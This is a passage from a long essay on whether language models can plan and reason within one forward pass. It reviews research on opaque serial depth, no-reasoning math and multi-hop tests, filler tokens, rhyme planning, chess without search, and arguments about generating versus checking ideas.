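Results about TC⁰ describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and they don't give a figure for a particular model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure that does. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through an intermediate step that people can read. In an ordinary language model every token is readable, so the longest unreadable stretch is one forward pass.

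They define the depth of a network as

Depth(f_θ) = min_C max_P Length(P).

Here f_θ is the function the network computes with its parameters θ, C is any circuit that computes the same function, and P is a path through that circuit. The size of C may grow only as a fixed power of the number of parameters. Otherwise, a giant table of every possible input and its answer would count as a shallow circuit. Each gate may combine two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or apply a simple function to one number. To add n numbers, the circuit adds them in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, which takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds.

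The paper works through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron ends with a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

1. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies the ReLU (1 step), which makes 2.
2. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by weights, all at once (1 step), adds the four products in pairs (2 steps) and applies the ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
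3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3.

The longest path therefore has 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps, although the network does many more operations than that in parallel.

For a transformer, the same reasoning gives a depth of

O(L(log T + log D)),

where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens in the text and D the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The O means "at most proportional to". The term log D comes from sums over that list, and log T from the attention heads, which add up contributions from all the tokens so far. Depth grows in proportion to the number of layers but only very slowly with the length of the text.

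Brown-Cohen and colleagues also did the full count for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. In the version with 27 billion parameters, the longest path has 11,322 + 20 log₂ T steps for a text of T tokens. That is 11,522 steps at 1,024 tokens, enough for a short prompt and the 450-word story, and 11,662 at the model's maximum length of about 131,000 tokens. Making the text 128 times as long adds only 140 steps.

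The figure of more than 11,000 steps is an upper bound, so a model may have less room for a hidden draft than it suggests. The researchers found it by constructing one circuit and measuring its longest path, and a shallower circuit might compute the same thing. The steps are also tiny. Most are parts of sums, and a single inference such as "Dallas is in Texas" may take a great many. Even an exact depth would describe only what the architecture permits, and the trained network may not have learned to chain anywhere near 11,000 useful steps.

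There is some reason to think that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning in one pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer this from a classic result about choosing actions when their outcomes are partly random. Under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve that problem in general. As with Sudoku, the result concerns the general case, so a network might still make easy plans in one pass.

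The measure also depends heavily on the architecture. In a recurrent network, which passes a state from each token to the next, the bound is O((L + T) log D), which grows in proportion to the length of the text. Continuous thoughts like Coconut's raise the measure drastically if people can't interpret them, because the model can then reason through many steps without producing anything readable. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns the idea into a specific measure and accompanies a proposal that AI companies disclose how much of this hidden reasoning their architectures allow.

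### Answers without a reasoning trace

Researchers can measure what a model does with its depth by making it answer immediately. In December 2025, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, this way on 907 math competition problems. About 600 came from an American middle-school contest and most of the rest from Hungarian high-school contests. The prompt contained ten example problems, each followed directly by its answer, and Greenblatt began the model's reply with "Answer:" so that the next tokens had to be the answer.

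Opus 4.5 got 45% of the 907 problems right without writing out any reasoning, and 90.6% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning first. The choice of problems mattered because the model may have seen well-known ones during training. On several older collections, it scored 80% to 90% without reasoning and did as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones, which suggests it had memorised answers. On the 907 problems, its accuracy fell steadily as difficulty rose.

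In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), Greenblatt translated such scores into the time a person needs for problems that the model gets right half the time. For Opus 4.5 that was about 3.5 minutes, and the figure had been doubling roughly every nine months. The times are meant to represent typical participants in the AIME, an invitational contest for strong American high-school students, but no participants were timed. Opus 4.5 estimated the times with reasoning switched on. Greenblatt found the estimates roughly reasonable, and they are good enough to rank problems by difficulty, but the 3.5-minute figure is less reliable than it looks.

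Even so, the model did in a pass or a few passes what takes a good student several minutes of written work, partly because it need not use the student's method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. Two paths through the network run in parallel. One estimates that the sum is about 92, the other computes that its last digit is 5, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrongly described the step-by-step method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

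Greenblatt also put meaningless text, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and Opus 4.5's answer. Accuracy rose from 45% to 51%. Three hundred words of mock Latin worked just as well, and so did repeating the problem several times. Telling the model that the numbers were there to distract it made almost no difference.

Filler of this kind can't lengthen the chain of steps, because the next number in a count carries no result back to the first layer. It only adds 300 positions at which the network can compute in parallel, all with the same number of layers. The filler gained 6 percentage points, while a reasoning trace gained more than 45. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a trace also lets the model check its work and choose how long to continue. But it fits the theory that written steps supply something that extra parallel computation does not.

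### Facts that depend on other facts

Mathematics problems vary too much to show how many steps in a row a network can take. Researchers therefore use multi-hop questions, in which the answer to one question is needed to ask the next. "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" has two hops, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes that sentence correctly, and Lindsey and colleagues tested whether it identifies Texas as an intermediate step. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the first using units that are easier to interpret. These units, called features, are mostly inactive, and many respond to one recognisable concept. The researchers found that features for Texas linked "Dallas" to "Austin". When they suppressed these features in the original model and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". So the model does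 use the intermediate step, although the researchers also found a more direct association from Dallas to Austin operating in parallel.

Such shortcuts make correct answers hard to interpret. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It may answer "the United States" because the actress and the country often appear in the same documents. They excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) trained models on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing anything down, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. How a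 model learned a fact therefore affects whether it can use that fact as a step.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, built a harder test from largely unrelated real facts. In one two-hop question, the model had to name the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. In one three-hop question, it had to find Pushkin's age at death, the state whose place in the order of joining the Union matches that number, and that state's flower. Pushkin died at 37 and Nebraska was the 37th state, so the answer is goldenrod. Every model had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

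| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025), no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025), no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. The Gemini figures are somewhat less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt started its answers for it and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. Hidden reasoning may still have occasionally gone undetected, or the unusual set-up may have lowered the scores.

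A shortage of layers can't be the only reason accuracy drops with each added hop. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. It had the same number of layers as before, but it could look up each fact in the text instead of recalling it from its parameters. Models also did somewhat better when they had to recall several separate facts and add them up than when each fact depended on the last, though the gap was smaller than Greenblatt had expected.

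A correct answer does not necessarily mean that the network took the hops in order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied two older models, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, as they answered questions with up to four hops. To read an internal state, they copied it into a different prompt and had the model put it into words. If the model had to finish each hop before starting the next, the intermediate facts would become readable in lower layers than the final answer. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 got right, the final answer was readable at layer 4 on average, and the first intermediate fact only between layers 5 and 6. This reversal did not occur on two-hop questions.

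Liu and colleagues suggest that the network first recalls many facts related to the question, and that later layers pick out the one that fits. An early guess at the answer can then influence the choice. This is closer to recognising an answer than to deriving it, and the difference matters for premise 4. The Texas experiment showed a model taking a real intermediate step, but the results on these longer questions suggest that smaller models sometimes reach the answer without taking the steps in sequence.

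### Reading the computation behind the dots

Filler text, such as dots or counting, is useful for studying hidden work because the filler itself contains no reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to add two atomic numbers, such as those of tungsten and carbon. Another was to solve a small system of equations in which each unknown depended on one before it. With filler before the answer, accuracy on the equations rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek and from 18% to 36% for Kimi. The gain on the atomic numbers was much smaller. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected, since the states at those positions can't contain anything about a question that comes later.

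To see what the network was doing, the researchers converted the internal state at each layer and dot into token scores, as if it had come from the last layer. In the addition task, the first atomic number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both atomic numbers were usually present but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them. With another language model interpreting the candidate tokens, the method recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases.

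A value can be readable without having any effect, so Brauer and colleagues also tested whether it influenced the answer. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the cached states at the dots from one question into the other. The first question's answer rose from about 96th place among the candidates to about 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The states at the dots therefore contribute to the result but do not determine it alone.

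The researchers then compared dots with written reasoning on the equations. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared in the network just before the token that stated it. With dots, the values appeared in the order of the layers, as they do when the model answers without filler, but spread over more positions. Hidden computation over filler therefore looks more like an ordinary pass that uses more positions than like a reasoning trace carried out silently.

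### Planning a rhyme

So far, the hidden steps have all led to an answer that comes next. Writing also requires preparation, in which a later word affects the words before it. Latent planning is an internal representation of future text that causally shapes the tokens leading up to it. The causal effect is essential because text can be predictable without being planned. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give an example in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*: many future tokens of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on can be predicted, though the program plans nothing.

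Rhyming couplets make a convenient test because the researcher knows where the rhyming word will fall and roughly how it must sound. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the first word of the second line. They had expected the model to write a sensible line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

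When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead, and it called the hunger "a powerful habit" rather than comparing it to a rabbit. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", several tokens before "rabbit" itself. Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while adding a feature for "green" changed the last word only when the researchers did it at the line break. They also added the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. For example, a line about moonlight that had ended with "the peaceful night" became one about a meadow that ended with "verdant green".

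This is strong evidence, but only for one model and these poems. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed the planning. They say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to present. Outsiders can't repeat the work on Claude because its parameters are private.

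Several groups have therefore run the test on open models. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, 2025) gave the carrot line to a small Google model. Hanna and Ameisen used models of increasing size from the Chinese Qwen-3 family. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the Plan?*, 2026) tested the widest range, 23 models. Ma and Rui (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026) examined where in the text the plan is located and whether it moves.

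| Study | Models | Could the researchers change the rhyme in advance? | Did the words before it prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, at the line break | Yes, in the examples shown |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B | No, only just before the rhyming word | No |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Yes, in the 8 and 14 billion versions | Not clearly; short phrases only |
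| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion | Yes, at the last word of the first line | Yes, above chance in all |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70 billion | At the line break only in Gemma-3 27B; elsewhere at the rhyme word | Not measured |

A simpler task gives the clearest evidence that planning grows with scale. Hanna and Ameisen had models complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an", but only because "accountant" follows it. The smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter version usually got "an" right, and its network contained features for "accountant" before it produced the article. When the researchers removed such features, models did worse on these cases, and when they amplified them in failed cases, models did much better. Medium-sized models could work out that one dog was left and still write "there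 are 1 dog", because that answer did not influence the verb in time.

Hanna and Ameisen distinguished two kinds of planning in models writing couplets. In forward planning, an early representation causes a later word; in backward planning, it also causes the words in between, so that the later word fits. When they altered the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes. The words in between changed too, but they didn't make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers removed the last word and had the model complete the line again, still steering it towards the new rhyme, it produced that rhyme no more often from the altered line than from the original.

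Maar and colleagues were more generous, concluding that planning is universal in models with at least a billion parameters. In one example, a line began "Soaring above" and ended with "sing". When they steered the model towards a different sound, it continued the line with "bathed in a golden light" instead. To test the words before the final one, they deleted the whole first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, even though nothing in the prompt now required a rhyme.

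Part of the disagreement is about the size of the effect. Maar and colleagues compare with chance, so a slight shift in wording towards the rhyme counts as an effect, while Hanna and Ameisen test whether the new line suits the new rhyme better than the old line does. The two groups also steer the models differently. Both could be right if models slightly favour words that fit the rhyme but seldom build the line around it. Hanna and Ameisen did find some preparation for set phrases such as "in the night", where the last word needs two or three words before it, and they found more of it in larger models.

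Ma and Rui's experiment raises further doubt about what counts as a plan. They could read the upcoming rhyme from the internal state at the line break in the larger models of all three families. But when they replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3 27B switched to the new rhyme, up to 63% of the time. In that model, five attention heads carry most of the information from the rhyme word to the line break. All the other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, kept using the last word of the first line. Such a model may have no stored plan, since it can refer back to "grab it" whenever it needs the sound. If so, steering at that last word, which worked in all of Maar and colleagues' models, might change how the model reads the first line rather than a plan for the second.

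The small model that Nainani and colleagues studied fits this pattern. It completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features for "habit" mattered only at the last step. But the same model sometimes planned when writing short programs. In one task it had to sort a list by the second item of each entry, and a feature for a number needed later in the line caused it to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test. Even within the same program, the model planned at some tokens and not at others.

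### From a couplet to an essay

Taken literally, premise 4 is false for at least some models. A network writing in one pass can represent a word about six tokens before producing it, consider two candidates for that word, and choose the earlier words to lead up to it. In Flower and Hayes's model of writing, this would count as a little planning, though it isn't visible in the text. A critic who says that the model merely picks one likely word after another overlooks this planning.

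An essay requires more complex planning than a couplet. In a couplet, the position of the rhyming word is known, and the sound that ends the first line leaves few candidates. An essayist has to decide what to argue, which objection to take first and what to leave out, and each decision changes the others. A forward pass is worst at long chains of dependent steps like these. Ma and Rui also looked for signs of coming words in ordinary text. Eight tokens ahead, they could predict the model's words no better than by guessing common ones, although they could detect a rhyme at about the same distance. The model might still plan the general content without choosing particular words. But the result suggests that the rhyme scheme prompts the planning, and that models do not routinely work out in advance how their sentences will end.

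Other researchers have predicted the topic of a coming paragraph, or features of a whole answer, from a model's internal states. Hanna and Ameisen do not accept this as evidence of planning, because those researchers did not show that the model uses the information. A prompt asking for an essay against school uniforms, for example, makes much of the essay predictable even without a plan.

A long text can also hold together without a hidden plan, because the plan can be in the text itself. If the opening paragraph of an essay promises three objections, that promise stays in the input, and the model can use it on every later pass to tell which objections are still to come. But the model has to promise three objections before it has worked out whether there are three good ones.

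Hanna and Ameisen suspect that longer plans are slow to develop partly for the reason habryka gave, which is that a network in pretraining never has to continue from its own choices, such as an "a" that should have been an "an". The largest model in their experiments had 14 billion parameters. The leading models, which have also had reinforcement learning, may plan further ahead. One could test this with the method of the couplet experiments, by altering a model's representation of an essay's conclusion before it writes the first paragraph and checking whether the arguments in the middle change to support the new conclusion.

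## Why a single pass might beat many steps of human thinking

A child who has just learned to multiply may work out 7 × 8 by adding eights, while most adults remember that it is 56. Adults can skip the steps because they, or whoever drew up the multiplication table, did them earlier. The main argument for one-pass writing applies this idea to whole texts. People planned, drafted and revised much of the text that models learn from, and training stores something of the result in the network's parameters. The network may then be able to produce comparable text without repeating that work. If so, people would still need an organised sequence of thoughts, as premise 2 says, but the task itself would not require one.

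### Doing the work in advance

In the boldest version of the argument, Dearnaley conjectures that writing text that a team of ordinary people would need days or weeks to perfect would be "a very rapid System 1 activity" for a very large model. Computer scientists call this amortisation. The developer does a great deal of computation once, during training, and each later answer then takes little.

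Suppose the writer of the funeral scene first had the widow weep, then say nothing, and finally laugh. The published story contains only the laugh. A network that learns to predict the laugh gets the result of three drafts without producing the first two. It also learns from millions of other finished texts, so it can pick up what the versions writers kept tend to have in common.

This is hard to test on stories because nobody can measure exactly how much work went into a scene or how much that work improved it, but researchers can measure both in chess.

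### Chess without search

A chess program normally chooses a move by searching. It tries out a move, the possible replies, its own answers to those and so on, then estimates who is winning in the positions it reaches. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network could learn the results of such searches well enough to play without searching. The network learned from Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time.

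1. The researchers took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess and extracted the positions.
2. For every legal move in every position, Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning after that move. This gave 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken Stockfish about 24 years to make one after another.
3. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict each estimate from the position and the move.
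4. During a game, the network estimated the value of every legal move, and the program played the one with the highest estimate.

In symbols, the program plays

â(s) = argmax_a Q̂(s, a),

where s is the position, a runs over the legal moves, and Q̂ is the network's estimate of the chance of winning after move a. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so each decision takes about 30 forward passes. But no pass uses the result of another, and a computer could run them all at once. The serial depth is that of a single pass.

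Memorization can't explain the results, because almost every game soon reaches positions that are not in the training data. The researchers also tested the network on 10,000 chess puzzles, and it had trained on the starting positions of just over 1% of them. The network found the whole solution to 95.4% of the puzzles. AlphaZero, with search, solved 95.6%, and Stockfish solved 99.8%.

In fast games on Lichess, the network was rated 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it was rated only 2299, while the version of Stockfish that had supplied the estimates reached 2713. The stronger side should score about 92% of the points with a gap of that size. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons why the network did so much better against people. People resign lost games, while programs play on. The two groups seldom play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable.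 Programs may also exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively.

The network's rating against people also reflects some help from Stockfish. In a completely winning position, several moves may all have an estimated chance of winning close to 100%, and the network has no record of its previous plan. It might start on a checkmate in five moves, switch to a different one, and eventually fail to win. So when its five best moves all scored above 99%, the researchers had Stockfish confirm the scores and choose among the moves. The network had reached those positions on its own, but it could not reliably win from them.

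Search also greatly improves networks that are already strong. The researchers ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same approach, each with and without search. The ratings below use the tournament's own scale. For those two engines, the first column gives the better of two versions without search.

| Network | Without search | With search |
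|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | 2299 | Not tested (Stockfish, its teacher: 2711) |

The programs differ in how they learned and in what they know about the game so far, so comparisons between rows are rough. Within each of the first two rows, a fairly short search raised the rating by more than 400 points. Training had given the networks much of the benefit of searching, but far from all of it.

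Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether larger networks would close the gap to Stockfish. They acknowledge that the transformers in Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team's *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) play better than their own at a similar size and with less computation, because the designers adapted them to chess. One of these transformers found the only saving move in a fortress, a position where the weaker side walls itself in and the stronger side can't break through. A program that searches may have to look very far ahead to discover this.

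The number of layers matters too. Among networks with the same number of parameters, those with two and four layers solved 55% and 41% of a smaller set of puzzles, respectively, while those with 8, 16 or 32 layers all solved about 80%. This may be because the network carries out some steps of a search from layer to layer, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. If so, the chess network doesn't fully support premise 4 either, because it has replaced a long visible sequence of steps with a short hidden one.

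Chess is an imperfect model for writing because Stockfish scored the bad moves as well as the good ones, whereas a published story contains only the sentences its author kept. A closer parallel is a version that the researchers trained only to predict the move Stockfish rated best. In tests with a small network, this version solved 66% of the puzzles, compared with 83% for the version that learned the value of every move. Much of the difference seems to come from the amount of data, since each position has about 30 moves to score but only one best move to predict.

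### Outplaying the players it learned from

Stockfish plays chess far better than any person, but language models learn mostly from people, many of them mediocre writers. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can still do better than the best of the people it imitates, at least in chess.

Researchers trained small transformers on Lichess games written out as text, one move after another. The models were given neither the rules nor a board, and a model lost if it produced no legal move in five attempts. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third from players up to 1500. When the temperature was close to zero, the first two played at about 1500, well above anyone in their training data, but the third did not play better than the players it learned from.

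The explanation is a kind of majority vote. Suppose k players contribute equally to the training data, and f_i(y|x) is the probability that player i makes move y in position x. A perfect imitator learns the average:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ_i f_i(y|x).

If the program draws moves from this average, the model plays as well as a randomly chosen player and can't beat the best one. But lowering the temperature (T) makes the most popular move more likely. For example, if three players each find the best move half the time and otherwise make a mistake that the other two never make, the average gives the best move a probability of 50% and each mistake about 17%. At T = 1, the model finds the best move half the time, as each player does. At T = 0.5, it finds the best move 75% of the time, and this rate approaches 100% as T approaches zero.

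In the experiment, lowering the temperature helped most in a small number of positions. By Stockfish's estimate, it raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players may play reasonably well until they blunder at a critical moment, and that different players blunder in different ways.

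The vote goes wrong when people share a mistake. If the three players all fall for the same trap 60% of the time, the model at low temperature makes that mistake every time. A lack of variety may also explain why the third model failed. Zhang and colleagues propose that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of a 1500 player and a 2000 player. In positions common enough to compare, the moves in the third model's data were less varied.

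The researchers found that lowering the temperature removed errors, but they found no sign that it led to solutions beyond those of a human expert. In writing, a majority vote should remove muddled sentences and slips of logic, because these vary from one writer to the next. But it would also favour the most common way to continue a story, which is often not the best one.

### Guessing the next token

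Two years earlier, *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) had compared people with models on the task used in pretraining. Sixty people guessed each next token of a passage from the web before the site revealed it. On average they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was right 56% of the time, and a model with less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3 beat every player. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and their scores stayed close to the average.

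A single guess shows little about which other tokens a player thought likely, so the researchers added a second game. Players saw two candidates for the next token and stated how probable it was that the first was the real one. The researchers used these answers to estimate the players' perplexity, which is 2^L, where L is the average of −log₂(p) and p is the probability a predictor gives the real token. A predictor that always gives the real token a probability of 1/8 has L = 3 and a perplexity of 8, the same as one that guesses uniformly among eight tokens. People again did worse than small models.

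The contest did not suit people well. Few have practice stating exact probabilities, and tokens often split words in odd places. When the researchers counted only whole words in the first game, the gap narrowed considerably.

Even so, the models were ahead, although people at the time wrote more coherently than GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model about the size of the one that won the second game. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that prediction and writing are different tasks. After "She opened the", a writer needs only one noun that works, while a predictor has to weigh every noun the author might have used. Prediction may also require knowing how often a rare surname appears on the web. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model can win at this game by storing more general knowledge and still be poor at planning. The result is therefore a modest start for the compression argument.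 Even a small network can learn more of the statistics of text than people can use in such a game, but good writing also requires picking a continuation and making the rest of the text fit it.

### Text that nobody has checked

The argument against one-pass writing starts from how easily readers mistake fluent text for thought. Constantin (2019), in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, examined the samples OpenAI published with GPT-2. They looked entirely normal when skimmed but were incoherent when read carefully. A story about unicorns read like a science press release, but the unicorns had one distinctive horn and, a sentence later, four. Another sample read like a fantasy novel, but in it the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk.

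Some of Constantin's acquaintances found nothing wrong even when asked to look for mistakes. Constantin herself noticed the absurdities in a sample about Spanish history, which interested her, but found nothing objectionable in one about video games, which did not. She connects this with the economist Robin Hanson's remark that much human talk is "babbling", in which people combine words that usually go together. Hanson found that most of his students learned which words belonged to a subject but gave the wrong answer when an exam question required the underlying concepts.

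Constantin concludes that GPT-2 could pass for a person with readers who were not concentrating. The result of a blind comparison of stories therefore depends partly on how closely people read them. If they read carelessly, their preference is weak evidence for premise 3, that the model's result is better.

Current models rarely give a unicorn the wrong number of horns in a short text, even in one pass. So some errors that seemed in 2019 to come from a lack of checking have disappeared without a separate checking step. We would expect this from the compression argument for common kinds of consistency, since nearly all published text is consistent about such details.

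### A generator and an assessor

In February 2025, Harth built on Constantin's essay in *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*. Harth divides human thinking into two components. The thought generator unconsciously produces the ideas that pop into a person's head. The thought assessor evaluates ideas consciously and deliberately, as when someone mulls over an idea and slowly realises that it was worse than it seemed. According to Harth, language models have only a generator. It went from worse than human to better than human within a few years, but the models' overall performance improved more slowly because they lacked an assessor.

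Harth also claims that most tests of AI measure generation almost exclusively, because a person or a model can guess the answers to a surprising number of questions in one take. Harth recalls that on an IQ test, most answers came immediately or not at all. Greenblatt's test of Opus 4.5 partly supports this claim, since the model solved about half as many competition problems without written reasoning as with it. But the other half depended on written steps, which is too many for the test to have measured generation almost exclusively.

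The division between the two components is open to question. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues only assesses moves proposed by someone else, estimating how good each one is in a single pass. If assessment in chess can be compressed into one pass, the important distinction may be between familiar and unfamiliar material, whichever component handles it. Harth admits that the essay's description of the two components is vague and needs more justification, and adds that a model may manage some assessment without a specialised component.

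### Seven cards in a circle

Harth uses a puzzle to show what a generator alone has trouble with. Hardly anyone could solve it at a glance, but many people can with a little thought. Seven cards lie in a circle, each with a number on it. Four consecutive cards each sit between two cards that show the same number. The other three each sit between two cards that show different numbers. The task is to find a possible sequence.

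People usually start by making all the numbers the same, but then all seven cards have matching neighbours. Changing one card gives 0-0-0-0-0-0-X. The second to fifth cards have matching neighbours, as required, but so does the last card, which sits between two zeros, making five cards instead of four.

It helps to write the numbers as a_1 to a_7 and let the second to fifth cards be the four with matching neighbours.

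1. The second card lies between the first and third, so a_1 = a_3. In the same way, the fourth card gives a_3 = a_5.
2. The third card gives a_2 = a_4, and the fifth gives a_4 = a_6.
3. The first six numbers therefore alternate between two values. Call these p and q, and call the seventh number r.
4. The sixth card lies between p and r, so these must differ. The seventh lies between q and p, so these must differ. The first lies between r and q, so these must differ as well.

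The three values are all different, and 0-1-0-1-0-1-2 is a solution. It is the only one, apart from the choice of numbers and the starting point.

No single step is difficult, but the tempting first answer is wrong, and one only finds that out by checking it. In April 2023, GPT-4 guessed an answer at once and got it wrong. After an update in June, it wrote out a chain of reasoning, which was still usually wrong but sometimes right. Newer reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's models, checked their conclusion and tried again if it failed. Harth concedes that a generator can in principle do any amount of sequential reasoning this way. Checking matters because a mistake at any step can ruin everything after it.

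In one-pass writing, the model would have to give the seven numbers straight away, without writing out any failed attempts. It could still find the answer internally if the chain of reasoning is short enough for its layers. It could also have learned the answer, since the puzzle and its solution are now on the web. The more explanations are published, the less reliably the puzzle tests reasoning.

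### Three types of reasoning

Harth suggests that sequential reasoning comes in three types, each a narrower and harder part of the one before.

- Type A is any reasoning in which steps depend on earlier ones. One example is the deduction that the first and third cards must match, and another is seeing that a chess move allows checkmate and is therefore bad.
- Type B is reasoning whose correctness nobody can easily verify.
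- Type C is the invention of a new concept that makes a problem easier to think about.

According to Harth, models in early 2025 could do a little of type A and were worse at type B, and it was unclear whether they could do any of type C. They did label the cards in the puzzle by whether the neighbours matched. This category is useful, but it may not count as new because the technique appeared many times in their training data.

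Type C also shows the compression argument's greatest strength and its greatest limitation. To illustrate, Harth has GPT-4o prove a theorem about abelian groups, a basic kind of structure in algebra, in a few lines. The proof is short because it uses two powerful ideas, including Pontryagin duality, that mathematicians had worked out long before. Harth estimates that the model inherited 99% of the work. Human experts inherit most of it too, so this alone doesn't count against the model. But people also built the concepts, and could then use each one as a single step towards the next. An ordinary model's parameters don't change while it writes, so whatever it works out has to stay in the text or in its internal states, and it can't turn a result into a new intuition partway through.

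### When training can replace the steps

*LLMs and computation complexity* compares two sentences that a model might have to complete with the same amount of computation per token. The first is "the richest country in North America is the United States of", where the next word is "America". The second ends with the result of applying SHA1 to "abc123" 500 times. SHA1 is a function that turns any text into a scrambled string of fixed length. Each application after the first needs the result of the previous one, and nobody knows a shortcut.

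If somebody had published the result of 500 steps of work, a network could memorise it and produce it in one step. How hard it is for a model to repeat an answer therefore depends mainly on whether its training data included that answer or something close to it, and little on how many steps people needed to reach it.

Most new problems have no published answer, so the model has to rely on similar cases. This works well if similar problems have similar solutions, as they often do in chess. Moving a pawn one square usually changes the chance of winning only a little, so a network can estimate the value of a new position from similar ones. But sometimes that pawn's position determines whether a sacrifice leads to checkmate, and then similar positions are misleading. This may be why the network of Ruoss and colleagues plays well in general but still makes occasional tactical mistakes. In SHA1,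 changing one letter of the input changes the output beyond recognition, so even a million solved examples would not help with the next one.

How exact the answer has to be also matters. A chess player can often win with the second-best move, but one false step makes a proof invalid.

Stories contain problems of both kinds. Many authors have described how a woman reacts to a letter she did not expect, so a model can learn to describe this well without trying out alternatives. But suppose the story is a mystery in which the postmark, a railway timetable and a lie told by the brother together prove that only the mother could have sent the letter. No earlier story contains this combination. The author has to work out who could have been where, and a change to the timetable may undo the solution. A model writing in one pass can imitate the way detectives explain such things, and its explanation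 may sound convincing even if the train it depends on had left before the letter was posted.

Finished texts are also poor evidence of how to avoid such mistakes because they leave out discarded drafts, though this also makes them a good source of polished sentences. If a mystery writer notices an inconsistency in the plot and rewrites three chapters, the published book doesn't show it. A model can learn from the book what a consistent plot looks like, but not how the writer found the inconsistency or what else the writer tried.

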